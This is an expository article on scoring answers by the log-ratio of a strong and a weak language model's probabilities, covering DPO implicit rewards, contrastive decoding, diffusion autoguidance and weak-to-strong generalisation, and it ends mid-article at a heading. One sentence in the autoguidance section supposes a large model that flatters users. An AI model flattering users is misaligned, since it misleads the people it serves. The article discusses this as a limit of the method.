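# Differences between a strong and a weak language model as a preference signal for alignment

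## How a difference between two models' probabilities can express a preference

A language model assigns probabilities to text, and two models will usually assign different probabilities to the same answer to a question. Since 2022, researchers have used these differences to score answers. An answer scores higher the more probable it is under a strong model relative to a weak one. This matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, because scores there usually come from human judgement, which is slow and expensive, whereas anyone who can run two models can compare their probabilities.

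In this literature, a "strong" model can mean one that is larger than the weak model, has had further training, or is better aligned with what people like. Authors often don't distinguish between these meanings, but a score based on a difference in size may not measure the same thing as one based on a difference in training.

### Answers, preferences and rewards

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. These products are very small, so researchers use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. A log-probability is zero or below, and an answer with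 a log-probability of −35 is e⁵, or about 148, times as probable as one with −40.

The log-ratio of an answer is its log-probability under the strong model minus its log-probability under the weak model. It equals the sum of the same difference calculated for each token.

The established way to train a model towards human preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it in three steps. Developers first train a model to respond to users' questions, typically by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches it to imitate given answers. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. The reward model gives any answer a number meant to track how much people would like it. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers with high rewards.

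The preferences come as preference pairs: two answers to one prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. To get from pairs to numbers, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and the probability that a person picks answer A over answer B is

P(A over B) = exp(r(x, A)) / (exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

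where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Only the gap counts: adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction. Training a reward model means adjusting it until the chosen answers in the data come out as probable winners.

The last step needs a brake, since a reward model is reliable only for answers like those it was trained on. Developers therefore keep a fixed copy of the starting model, the reference model, and penalise the model in training for moving away from it. Writing π for the model in training and π_ref for the reference model, the objective is to maximise

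average of r(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it equals the average log-ratio of π to π_ref over the answers that π generates. The positive number β sets how strongly π is penalized for moving away from π_ref.

### From the reward to the log-ratio

This objective has an exact solution, which relates rewards to log-ratios. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the derivation that most later work relies on.

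Since the KL divergence is an average over the model's own answers, both terms of the objective fit under one average. The best π is the one that maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

or, after division by −β, the one that minimises the average of

log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) − r(x, y) / β

Now define a new distribution, the reference model reweighted by the exponentiated reward:

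π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) over all possible answers, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. In terms of π_r, the quantity to minimise becomes KL(π ‖ π_r) − log Z(x), averaged over prompts. Z(x) does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the optimum is π = π_r.

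Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both answers in a preference pair. It therefore cancels in the Bradley-Terry model, which uses only the difference between the two answers' rewards. The remaining term is the implicit reward, which is β times the log-ratio of the probabilities that the trained model and its reference model give an answer.

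Suppose, for example, that only two answers exist, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 under the reference model and rewards 0 and 1, and let β be 1. Reweighting and normalising gives new probabilities of about 0.60 and 0.40. The log-ratios are −0.30 and 0.70, so they differ by 1, which is also the difference in reward. The log-ratios rank the better answer first, even though the trained model still gives it the lower probability because it started at only 0.2.

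Rafailov and colleagues used the result to drop the separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), puts the implicit reward into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the language model so that chosen answers have higher implicit rewards than rejected ones. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for conventional RLHF at its best setting.

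### What the derivation assumes

The derivation assumes that π can be any distribution and that training reaches the optimum, but a real network can represent only some distributions and its training stops short of it. The derivation also requires the reference model to give every answer a probability above zero, and β to be positive. Interpreting the result as a human preference further requires that people choose roughly as the Bradley-Terry model describes.

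The most important assumption here is that training starts from the reference model and moves it towards an existing reward, which the log-ratio then recovers from the change. This holds for a preference-trained model and its own reference model, but not for a large and a small model that a company trained separately on internet text. Neither of those models started from the other, and their differences don't come from training on human preference pairs.

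The algebra can nonetheless be used in reverse to derive a reward from any pair of models. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) point out in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* that any fine-tuned model, whatever the method of fine-tuning, is the optimal solution for a reward equal to its log-ratio to the pre-trained model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) go further in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* and treat any model as the reward-trained version of any other, under mild conditions. Because this "reward" is defined as whatever distinguishes the two models, it is little evidence of what people prefer.

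Christian and colleagues also show that a difference between two models' probabilities can have little to do with quality. They gave the instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and ranked the models' shared vocabulary of more than 85,000 tokens by how strongly a reward leading from Gemma to Llama would favour each one. "Freedom" came top, and "Love" came second from bottom, above only a formatting token. "Freedom" beat "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models they tried, and the gap mostly grew with model size. Neither word is a better answer than the other, so the score reflected a difference in values between the two model families.

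Christian and colleagues also found that the raw log-ratio can be misleadingly large for improbable tokens. A token with log-probability −20 under one model and −35 under the other has a log-ratio of 15, larger than almost any sensible token would get, though neither model would produce it in practice. They corrected for this by multiplying each log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models.

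### A worked example

Take two answers to the same prompt and compare a larger with a smaller model.

| Answer | Log-probability, larger model | Log-probability, smaller model | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −40 | −46 | 6 |
| B | −35 | −38 | 3 |

The larger model alone makes B about 148 times as probable as A. The smaller model makes B nearly 3,000 times (e⁸) as probable as A. Both answers are more probable under the larger model, but A's probability rises by a larger factor, so A has the higher log-ratio. Ranking by log-ratio therefore puts A above B, the reverse of the ranking by the larger model's own probabilities.

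With β at 0.1, Rafailov and colleagues' default, the gap in implicit reward is 0.1 × (6 − 3) = 0.3. The Bradley-Terry probability for A is then σ(0.3), about 0.57. With β at 0.5, their setting for summarisation, it would be 0.82, and with β at 1 it would be 0.95. Changing β does not change which answer ranks first. In DPO, β is part of the training run, but no training run fixes it for two off-the-shelf models. The 0.57 therefore depends on a conventional choice of β, and only the order of the answers is informative.

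The order can depend on length, because the log-ratio is a sum over tokens. If A had 30 tokens and B had 10, A would gain 0.2 per token and B 0.3, so dividing by length would put B first. *LaSeR* (2025) reports log-ratios, measured against Qwen2.5-7B-Base, for 32 attempts by Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B at one competition mathematics problem. The running total rose with the number of tokens in every attempt, and longer attempts tended to finish with higher scores. Wrong solutions to such problems are generally longer than right ones, so the bias towards length favours wrong answers here.

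### Size contrasts and training contrasts

The larger and smaller models in the example form a size contrast, a comparison of two models that differ mainly in their number of parameters. A training contrast compares the same or a similar model before and after further training. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds within Alibaba's Qwen3 family. Its training contrast compares a 4-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, and its size contrast compares the ordinary 4-billion-parameter model with a 0.6-billion-parameter one.

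Many pairs mix the two. The log-ratio of a large, further-trained model to a small, untrained one splits exactly into a training part and a size part:

log-ratio (large trained to small base) = log-ratio (large trained to large base) + log-ratio (large base to small base)

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) encountered this split in *Learning beyond Teacher*, where they trained small models on a larger model's scores. They argue that the larger model's log-ratio to its own earlier version is a well-defined implicit reward, while its log-ratio to the small model's starting point "can be noisier" because the two base models differ in knowledge and capacity. Removing the part of the score that comes from the difference in size improved the small models' results in mathematics and code. Even without this correction, training on a 30-billion-parameter model's scores produced better small models than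 ordinary distillation did.

A training contrast is the better-founded of the two, but it has defects even when the training used human preferences. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained implicit and conventional reward models from the same six language models on the same preference data. When they paraphrased or translated the test answers, the implicit models ranked them less accurately than the conventional ones did. They attribute this to the implicit score's dependence on the particular tokens in an answer. Training that raises the implicit reward of one wording can leave the reward of a synonymous wording unchanged, or even lower it. When the test requests changed from general ones to mathematics or code, the implicit models did as well as the conventional ones or better.

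In the same paper, Razin and colleagues show that a model can score answers accurately without being able to produce them. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on preference pairs about Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. The implicit reward distinguished valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy on new graphs, but the model could not generate any valid routes. Training had raised the log-ratios of correct answers relative to wrong ones but left the correct answers' absolute probabilities tiny.

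### Scoring, generating and steering

Researchers put either kind of contrast to three uses. The simplest is to score existing answers. A researcher computes the log-ratio for each of two answers to a prompt and marks the answer with the higher one as chosen. This yields a preference pair without a human judge. *Dr. SoW* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) extends this from DPO's own pair of models to 221 pairings within two model families. In these pairings, "strong" means better aligned.

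The difference between two models' probabilities can also be used to generate the answers in a preference pair. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026), the chosen answer comes from sampling tokens that became more probable in a small model after preference training. The rejected answer comes from ordinary sampling of a larger model. The two answers are not compared afterwards. The chosen one is assumed to be better because it was built to have a high log-ratio, so an error in that signal passes directly into the training data.

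The remaining use is to apply the difference at every token, either to steer a model while it writes or to teach another model. Contrastive decoding, the 2022 method with which this line of work began, steers by the difference between a large and a small model. For teaching, Yu and colleagues build an artificial teacher from three sets of logits:

teacher = softmax( z_base + α (z⁺ − z⁻) )

z_base comes from the starting version of the model in training, z⁺ and z⁻ come from the stronger and weaker of two smaller models, and α sets how strongly their difference counts. The formula is the earlier solution written differently. It reweights a reference model by an exponentiated reward, where the reward is the log-ratio of the two small models and α replaces 1/β. *Inference-Time Weak-to-Strong Transfer for Efficient Distillation* (2026) derives it this way from a KL-regularised objective at each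 position. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares a small teacher before and after reinforcement learning and trains the student only on the shift that this training produced.

Comparing the models token by token adds two requirements. The models must share a vocabulary so that their logits refer to the same tokens, and the score must be valid for partial answers, which it may not be even if it is valid for whole ones. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) identifies this problem in reward models trained only on whether a finished solution is correct. Training constrains the sum of the log-ratios over the whole solution, but the user treats the partial sum as a judgement of the steps so far.

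### What a larger model learns to do

Developers pre-train language models to predict text, and a larger model predicts it better. The main doubt about size contrasts is that this training doesn't guarantee that people want the answers to which the larger model gives more probability than the smaller one does.

Lambert gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a very large model with no preference training. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it names George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and a convention on plant varieties. This is a reasonable guess at what a scraped web page might contain, but a poor answer.

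Rafailov and colleagues raise a harder case, a misconception that half of all people believe. A good model should be able to describe it but should not assert it half the time. Suppose a large model has learned how people write and gives the misconception and the truth a probability of 0.5 each, while a small model that has learned little about the topic gives them 0.1 and 0.2. The log-ratio is log 5, about 1.6, for the misconception and log 2.5, about 0.9, for the truth. Comparing the two models this way scores the misconception higher than the truth, even though both models are reasonable predictors of text.

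The opposite example is just as easy to construct. If the small model already repeats the misconception and the large one has also learned the correction, the correct answer's probability rises by a larger factor between the two models, so the log-ratio favors it. People often prefer correct answers, and larger models are generally more accurate, so there is some reason to expect a size contrast to help where quality depends on knowledge. That reason is weaker for tone, brevity or whether to refuse a request, because predicting what someone would write is a poor guide to what a user wants.

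## Contrastive decoding with a large and a small model

Contrastive decoding uses the difference between a large and a small model to choose words during text generation. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) developed it in *Contrastive Decoding* to address problems with the usual ways of generating long texts. Always picking the most probable continuation makes the text dull and repetitive, while sampling at random from the model's probabilities tends to make it wander off topic.

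Repetition is worse in smaller models. When Li and colleagues generated the most probable text from OpenAI's GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, 71% of four-token sequences were repeats, compared with 40% for the much larger GPT-3. If a small model shows a fault more strongly than a large one, subtracting the small model's log-probabilities from the large one's should penalise that fault. Li and colleagues call the large model the expert and the small one the amateur. Both had only learned to predict text, so "strong" here refers to size, not alignment.

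### How the method picks a token

At each position, the method picks the candidate token with the highest log-ratio of expert probability to amateur probability. A plausibility rule limits the candidates to tokens whose expert probability is at least a tenth of the highest expert probability at that position.

Suppose three tokens have the probabilities below, and the third would turn the sentence into nonsense.

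| Token | Expert | Amateur | Log-ratio | Plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | yes |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.10 | yes |
| Third | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 2.30 | no |

The third token has the highest log-ratio because the expert gives it ten times the probability that the amateur does, even though the expert's probability is only 0.001. The threshold is a tenth of 0.5, or 0.05, so it excludes this token. The second token then has the highest log-ratio. The expert's most probable token has a lower one because the amateur gives it the same probability as the expert does.

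Real vocabularies contain many tokens like the third. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the token "NetMessage" had the highest log-ratio of any token, 10.6, although its probability was only 3 in a billion under the expert and 8 in a hundred trillion under the amateur. The most probable tokens under the expert were "Hawaii" and "Honolulu", which repeated earlier words. With the plausibility rule, the method chose the correct token, "1961", which had a probability of only 0.1 under the expert.

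The rule also helps when both models give the correct token a high probability. GPT-2 splits "unicorn" into two tokens, and after the first, both models give the second a probability of about 0.99. Its log-ratio is only 0.0006, so many bad tokens would score higher without the rule. The expert gives every other token far less than a tenth of 0.99, so the rule leaves only the correct token.

Li and colleagues evaluated the method with MAUVE, an automatic score from 0 to 1 for how closely a set of generated texts resembles human writing. Removing the rule lowered the score from 0.92 to 0.01. The raw log-ratio is therefore not a usable measure of quality over the whole vocabulary, and the method also needs the expert's absolute probabilities. Christian and colleagues' weighting of log-ratios by average probability addresses the same problem.

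### What readers preferred

For the main test, Li and colleagues used the first 32 words of news articles, Wikipedia articles and stories as prompts and generated 256-token continuations. The experts were GPT-2 XL and Meta's OPT-13B, and the amateurs were the smallest models in the same families, with 100 and 125 million parameters. Crowdworkers read two continuations of each prompt and chose which was more coherent and which was more fluent.

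On average, readers chose contrastive decoding for coherence 2.6 times as often as nucleus sampling, a standard method that samples only from the most probable tokens, and 6.4 times as often as typical decoding, another sampling method. For fluency, they chose it 1.4 times as often as nucleus sampling. This preference reversed for stories from GPT-2 XL, where readers found nucleus sampling more fluent in 49% of comparisons and contrastive decoding in 40%.

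These judgements are direct evidence about human preferences, but the two models differed in more than size. The amateur saw only the last token of the prompt, while the expert saw all of it, and this difference favours text that stays connected to the prompt. When Li and colleagues gave the amateur the full prompt, coherence and fluency fell slightly, so most of the benefit probably came from the difference between the models themselves.

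Li and colleagues also scored existing Wikipedia-style texts. The expert alone gave repetitive text the highest log-probability per token, −0.79, compared with −2.93 for sampled text and −3.20 for human writing. The log-ratio reversed this order and separated repetitive text, at 0.21, from sampled text at 0.59 and human writing at 0.62. Human writing scored only 0.03 per token higher than sampled text, even though the sampled text often wandered off topic.

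Contrastive search, which Yixuan Su helped develop, avoids repetition without a second model by penalising tokens whose internal representations are too similar to those of earlier tokens. In *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding*, Su and Xu (2022) asked four native speakers which of two GPT-2 XL texts a human was more likely to have written. The speakers chose contrastive search in 65% to 69% of comparisons, depending on the type of text, and contrastive decoding in 30% to 33%. MAUVE gave the opposite ranking. Much of what readers liked in the original evaluation may therefore have been the absence of repetition and drift, rather than a broader quality that only a larger model has.

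Contrastive decoding did worse where the most probable text was already good. In summarisation, Li and colleagues found that subtracting a smaller summarisation model's log-probabilities reduced overlap with reference summaries compared with using the larger model alone.

### Reasoning and the ranking of answers

O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, adapted the method to problems with correct answers. They kept the plausibility rule but gave the log-ratio an adjustable weight λ:

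new probability ∝ p_expert × (p_expert / p_amateur)^λ

This is the previous section's formula for a reward-trained model, with the expert as the reference model, the log-ratio as the reward and λ in place of 1/β. At λ = 0 the expert is unchanged, and as λ grows the choice approaches the original method's. In the example above, λ = 0.5 gives the first two tokens weights of 0.50 and 0.52, so the second ranks slightly higher. With λ = 0.25 the weights are 0.50 and 0.39, and the first token still ranks first.

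The main expert was Meta's LLaMA-65B, and the amateur was a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the same data. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, the expert alone solved 51.0%. Contrastive decoding raised this to 57.7% at λ = 0.25 and 56.8% at λ = 0.5, but accuracy fell to 44.6% at λ = 1. The gains appeared only when the prompt led the model to write out its reasoning. Contrastive decoding did not improve accuracy on MATH, a much harder set on which the expert solved about a tenth of the problems.

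O'Brien and Lewis read 100 of the GSM8K answers. With contrastive decoding, the model left out fewer steps and misread fewer questions, but calculation errors rose from 4 to 8, and the total number of wrong answers fell only from 54 to 52. In a larger sample, the answers copied less from the question. Factual recall became slightly worse, with accuracy on TriviaQA falling from 72.2% to 69.9%.

Contrastive decoding can also rank finished answers, which is closer to labelling a preference pair. HellaSwag asks which of several endings best continues a description. Ranking the endings by LLaMA-65B's own probabilities gave 84.2% accuracy, and the contrastive score raised it to 88.0%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy rose from 56.1% to 59.7%. With λ at 0.5, accuracy on six other multiple-choice tests changed by at most one percentage point. The score is divided by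 length, which reduces the length bias of a summed log-ratio. Because the score includes the expert's own log-probability as well as the log-ratio, the HellaSwag result supports using the log-ratio to correct a large model's judgement, but not to replace it.

### Which small models work

Li and colleagues tried every pairing of model sizes within the GPT-2 family. Pairing the largest expert with the smallest amateur produced the best text. Using the same model in both roles produced highly repetitive text because there was no difference between expert and amateur, and using an amateur larger than the expert made the text worse.

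However, a weaker amateur is not always better. Li and colleagues also tried a trigram model, which predicts each token from counts of three-token sequences. It is far weaker than any GPT-2 model, but using it as the amateur gave a MAUVE score of only 0.73. They concluded that its mistakes were too different from the expert's to help identify the expert's faults.

O'Brien and Lewis found that training matters as well as size. They paired LLaMA-65B with several amateurs on GSM8K, keeping λ at 0.5.

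| Amateur | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| None | 51.0% |
| 1.5B, fully trained | 56.8% |
| 7B, after 10% of its training | 57.0% |
| 7B, after 23% of its training | 56.8% |
| 7B, fully trained | 49.9% |

The fully trained 7-billion-parameter model worsened the expert's performance, but early versions of it helped as much as the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The models in all three 7B rows are the same size, so size alone can't explain the result.

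Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) had less success in *DoLa*. With LLaMA-7B as the amateur, the 65-billion-parameter expert's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 51.2% to 44.0%, the same direction of effect that O'Brien and Lewis found. Chuang and colleagues then tried smaller amateurs, down to 1.3 billion parameters. The smallest worked better than the 7B model, but most results only matched the expert alone.

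The choice of amateurs may explain the disagreement. The 1.5-billion-parameter model that O'Brien and Lewis used had the same architecture and training data as the expert, but its weights are not public. Chuang and colleagues used models from OpenLLaMA, an independent reproduction of LLaMA, and Sheared-LLaMA, models made by cutting down larger ones. They also appear to have subtracted the amateur's scores at full weight, which O'Brien and Lewis had found worked less well than a lower weight. The two sets of trials can't separate these possible causes, but they show that the gain on GSM8K is fragile.

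Chuang and colleagues also found a case where the contrast amplified an unwanted difference. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the prompt mentions "I have no comment" as a possible answer. LLaMA-33B gave this answer 38% of the time on its own and 63% under contrastive decoding with the 7B amateur. The share of truthful answers rose from 62.5% to 81.5%, but the share of informative ones fell from 69% to 45%. Chuang and colleagues suspect that the larger model was better at following the instruction in the prompt and that the subtraction exaggerated that advantage.

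Results with Meta's later Llama 2 models were also uneven. *Speculative Contrastive Decoding* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2023) paired the 70-billion-parameter model with the 7-billion-parameter one. The share of programming problems solved rose from about 29% to 37%, but accuracy on GSM8K rose by less than a percentage point. Pairing the chat versions of the two models brought no significant improvement on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 judges answers to everyday requests. Of the paper's tests, AlpacaEval comes closest to measuring human preference, but the larger model already won about 95% of its comparisons there and had little room to improve.

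### Shared faults or a still larger model

According to Li and colleagues, contrastive decoding works because subtraction removes faults that both models share but that are stronger in the amateur. In *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*, Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024) give a more exact explanation, that the method estimates the output of a model larger than the expert.

Write e for the expert's logit for a token and a for the amateur's. The weighted method uses

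(1 + λ)e − λa = e + λ(e − a)

The difference e − a is the change in the token's logit from the smaller model to the larger one. Adding λ times that change to e continues the trend beyond the expert. If every token's logit lies on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of model size, the result is exactly the logit of a hypothetical model whose size s is given by

log s = log s_expert + λ(log s_expert − log s_amateur)

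Chang and colleagues prove this for an equivalent weighting, which differs only by a constant factor on all the logits. For O'Brien and Lewis's 65-billion and 1.5-billion-parameter models, a λ of 0.5 corresponds to a model with about 430 billion parameters, and a λ of 1 to one with 2.8 trillion. Accuracy on GSM8K was well above the expert's at 0.5 and well below it at 1, as one would expect if the straight line held only up to some model size. The theorem does not cover the original method, which has no finite λ.

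On this account, a large difference in size helps because a trend measured over a longer range is a better basis for extrapolation. This is also why the models should come from one family. If an amateur trained on different data mentions one politician more often than the expert does, contrastive decoding will overcorrect and favour a rival, regardless of the facts. Chang and colleagues give the example of a text that names the wrong US president.

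Extrapolating in a straight line fails most clearly on easy questions. In Chang and colleagues' example, the clues in a question point to bees. Both models give "bees" a high probability, but only the expert also gives some probability to "invertebrates". The logit for "invertebrates" therefore rises steeply with model size, and extrapolation ranks it first, although many invertebrates don't fit the clues. Chang and colleagues call this "obvious blindness". The plausibility rule prevents it only when the expert gives the less obvious answer less than a tenth of the probability it gives the obvious one.

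Chang and colleagues tested the idea with an alternative method that fits a curve to each token's probability across several model sizes and lets the curve level off. The expert was Pythia 6.9B, an openly available model, and the amateur had 70 million parameters. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the correct answer more probability. On the science questions of QASC, contrastive decoding lowered perplexity from 8.13 to 7.74, and the new method did about as well, at 7.77. They then made the same questions easier by adding the relevant facts to the prompt. Contrastive decoding now barely lowered perplexity, from 5.70 to 5.69, while the new method lowered it to 5.02. This is good evidence that subtracting the amateur penalises correct answers that a small model can also give.

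A preference signal with this defect would be weakest on the simplest requests, which a small model already answers correctly. Imitating an even larger pre-trained model also does not resolve the general doubt about size contrasts.

Chang and colleagues note that the two models can differ in the amount of toxic text or preference data in their training instead of in size, and that the subtraction then extrapolates in that direction. DExperts, a 2021 method that Li and colleagues name as the closest forerunner of their own, contrasts a model trained on non-toxic text with one trained on toxic text, so its developers chose the direction of the difference to match a preference.

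### Image models guided by a worse version of themselves

Both explanations require the weak model to resemble the strong one, but the experiments with language models never varied the type of error on its own. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*, did so with image generators. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image remains. At each step, their method runs a strong and a weak model and computes

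guided prediction = weak + w (strong − weak)

When w is above 1, this moves past the strong model's prediction and away from the weak model's, as contrastive decoding does with logits. Karras and colleagues note the similarity.

They took a well-trained model and damaged two copies of it, one more heavily than the other. They measured the results with FID, a distance between generated and real images for which lower is better. The undamaged model scored 2.56. They first applied dropout, which switches off random parts of a network. The strong copy, with 5% dropout, scored 4.98, and the weak copy, with 10%, scored 15.00. Guiding the strong copy with the weak one brought the score down to 2.55, fully reversing the damage. They then repeated the test with extra input noise instead of dropout. The strong copy scored 3.96, the weak copy scored 9.73, and guidance brought the score back to 2.56.

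Karras and colleagues then damaged one copy with dropout and the other with noise. No strength of guidance improved on using the less damaged copy alone. The weak model was still much worse than the strong one, so a difference in quality was not enough for guidance to help, and the weak model also had to have the same fault as the strong one to a greater degree.

Karras and colleagues attribute this to training, which penalises a model heavily for missing any example. A model with limited capacity therefore spreads its probability too widely and sometimes produces broken images. A weaker version of the same model spreads it even more widely, in roughly the same places. Guidance changes little where the two models' predictions agree. Elsewhere, the difference between them tends to point back towards realistic images. The gap between the models must also be large enough to outweigh the random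 differences between any two training runs.

With undamaged models, the best guide was smaller than the main model and had received a sixteenth of the training. It improved FID from 2.56 to 1.34. A full-size guide with less training gave 1.51, while a smaller guide with full training gave only 2.13, so most of the benefit came from the difference in training. O'Brien and Lewis similarly found that early versions of the 7B model worked better than a model that was only smaller.

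Karras and colleagues report that guiding an intact model with deliberately degraded copies of itself "did not work at all", presumably because the intact model did not have those faults to begin with. *In-situ Autoguidance* (2025) nonetheless proposes a guide of this type, made by turning on dropout in the main model during generation. The method rests on the hypothesis that the guide's errors need only be larger than the main model's and similar in direction.

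The analogy with text is limited because FID measures resemblance to real images, and Karras and colleagues left tests against measures of human preference to future work. But the weak model must still have the flaw that subtracting it is meant to remove. If a large language model flatters users and a small one does not, subtracting the small one cannot remove the flattery and may increase it.

### Which errors the contrast corrects

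More recent work examines where contrastive methods fail, often using pairs that differ in something other than size. The most detailed evidence comes from models that answer questions about sound recordings. *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model as both expert and amateur. The expert receives the recording, while the amateur receives either no recording or a noisy one. The subtraction should favour answers that depend on the sound.

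Lin and colleagues had GPT-4o classify each error made under ordinary decoding, then checked how often contrastive decoding corrected each type. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni, it corrected 41% of errors in which the model claimed there was no audio and 34% of those in which it guessed or refused to answer, but only 23% of errors backed by specific reasoning and 19% of flat assertions.

These rates largely explain the differences between models. Qwen2.5-Omni made many errors of the correctable types, and its average score on SAKURA, a test of audio perception, rose from 69.6% to 82.7% when the amateur got no recording. Nearly all of Audio Flamingo 3's errors were confident assertions, and its score on MMAU, a test that requires more reasoning, fell from 75.0% to 73.9% with the same method. Lin and colleagues found that the amateur's output in Qwen2.5-Omni was full of hesitation markers such as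 "Hmm" and "Sorry". Subtracting it suppressed hesitant answers but did little to correct confident mistakes.

If the same holds for size contrasts, they will be least reliable on answers that are wrong but confidently argued, which is where a preference signal is most needed. When both models make an error with equal confidence, the log-ratio is near zero, so the subtraction cannot detect the error.

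*Multi-Amateur Contrastive Decoding for Text Generation* (2025) argues that no single amateur model shows all of a model's faults, such as repetition, invented facts and shifts in style, so it combines several. It reports better fluency, coherence and diversity than the original method. *LightReasoner* (2025) notes that the contrast is meaningful only if the gap in ability between the models is large enough, and uses the difference as a training signal instead of computing it for every new text. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) contrasts models that differ in training rather than size, and uses the resulting answers as training data.

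*LoopCD* (2026) applies contrastive decoding within a single model that passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly before producing a token. It treats the prediction after the last pass as the expert and the prediction after an earlier pass as the amateur. This improves reasoning on average, but when the later passes have moved away from a better early prediction, subtracting the early prediction reinforces the mistake.

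## Disagreement between a strong student and its weak teacher

Contrastive decoding favours the strong model wherever the two models differ. In weak-to-strong generalisation, by contrast, a strong model (the student) trains on labels produced by a weak one (the teacher). The student often becomes more accurate than its teacher, which requires it to disagree with some of the teacher's answers. These experiments therefore test whether a strong model is right when it disagrees with a weak one.

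*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) introduced the setup as a small-scale version of a future problem, where people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak teacher takes the place of the human supervisors.

### The share of the gap recovered

Burns and colleagues used pre-trained models from the GPT-4 family that spanned a ten-million-fold range of training compute. For each task, they fine-tuned a small model on correct labels to make the teacher, then fine-tuned a larger model on the teacher's labels for new examples. For comparison, they fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels instead and called its performance the ceiling.

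"Strong" here means larger and pre-trained with more compute. The teacher has had task-specific training that the student lacks, so the student doesn't necessarily start out more accurate.

The main measure is the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

In one side experiment, the old image classifier AlexNet labelled photographs to train a much newer model. AlexNet's accuracy was 56.6%. The newer model reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones. AlexNet's labels therefore produced 41.5% of the improvement over the teacher that correct labels produced (7.6 of 18.3 percentage points).

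A student that recovers a larger share of its gap is not necessarily the better model, because each student has its own ceiling. A less capable student in the same experiment reached 60.7%, but its ceiling was 63.7%, so it recovered about 58% of its gap.

### Language tasks, chess and human preferences

The language tasks were 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, which Burns and colleagues converted to yes-or-no questions. Students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than 50%. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% when the teacher was close to them in size, but almost nothing with the smallest teachers. Some students of much weaker teachers did worse on the puzzles than the same model without fine-tuning.

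The third task was reward modelling, in which teacher and student learned to predict which of two chatbot answers a person had preferred. The data came from the training of ChatGPT's reward models. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the teacher was not much smaller than the student.

Burns and colleagues leave the reason for this open, but their experiments provide some evidence. Students with much smaller teachers improved at first, then lost accuracy during the first pass through the training data because they began to copy the teacher's mistakes. Stopping at the best point recovered about five percentage points more, but finding that point requires the correct labels. On the language tasks, they stopped training early using held-out weak labels, but they did not do this for preferences, so the comparison between tasks is somewhat uneven.

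The other clue concerns how clearly the pre-trained model represents the task. Burns and colleagues first trained students to predict the text of the conversations and answers, without telling them which answers people had preferred. This raised the share recovered by 10 to 20 points. Combined with ideal stopping, it raised the share to 30–40%, close to the results on the other tasks.

The language tasks probably had an advantage because many resemble questions that people ask and answer online, and the largest models could often do them well after seeing five examples in a prompt. Text that records which of two chatbot answers someone liked better is presumably much rarer. The larger models could learn these preferences from human labels, but weak labels brought out little of that ability. This supports the earlier concern about comparing models of different sizes, that extra pre-training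 helps more with knowledge than with what people want.

### The auxiliary confidence loss

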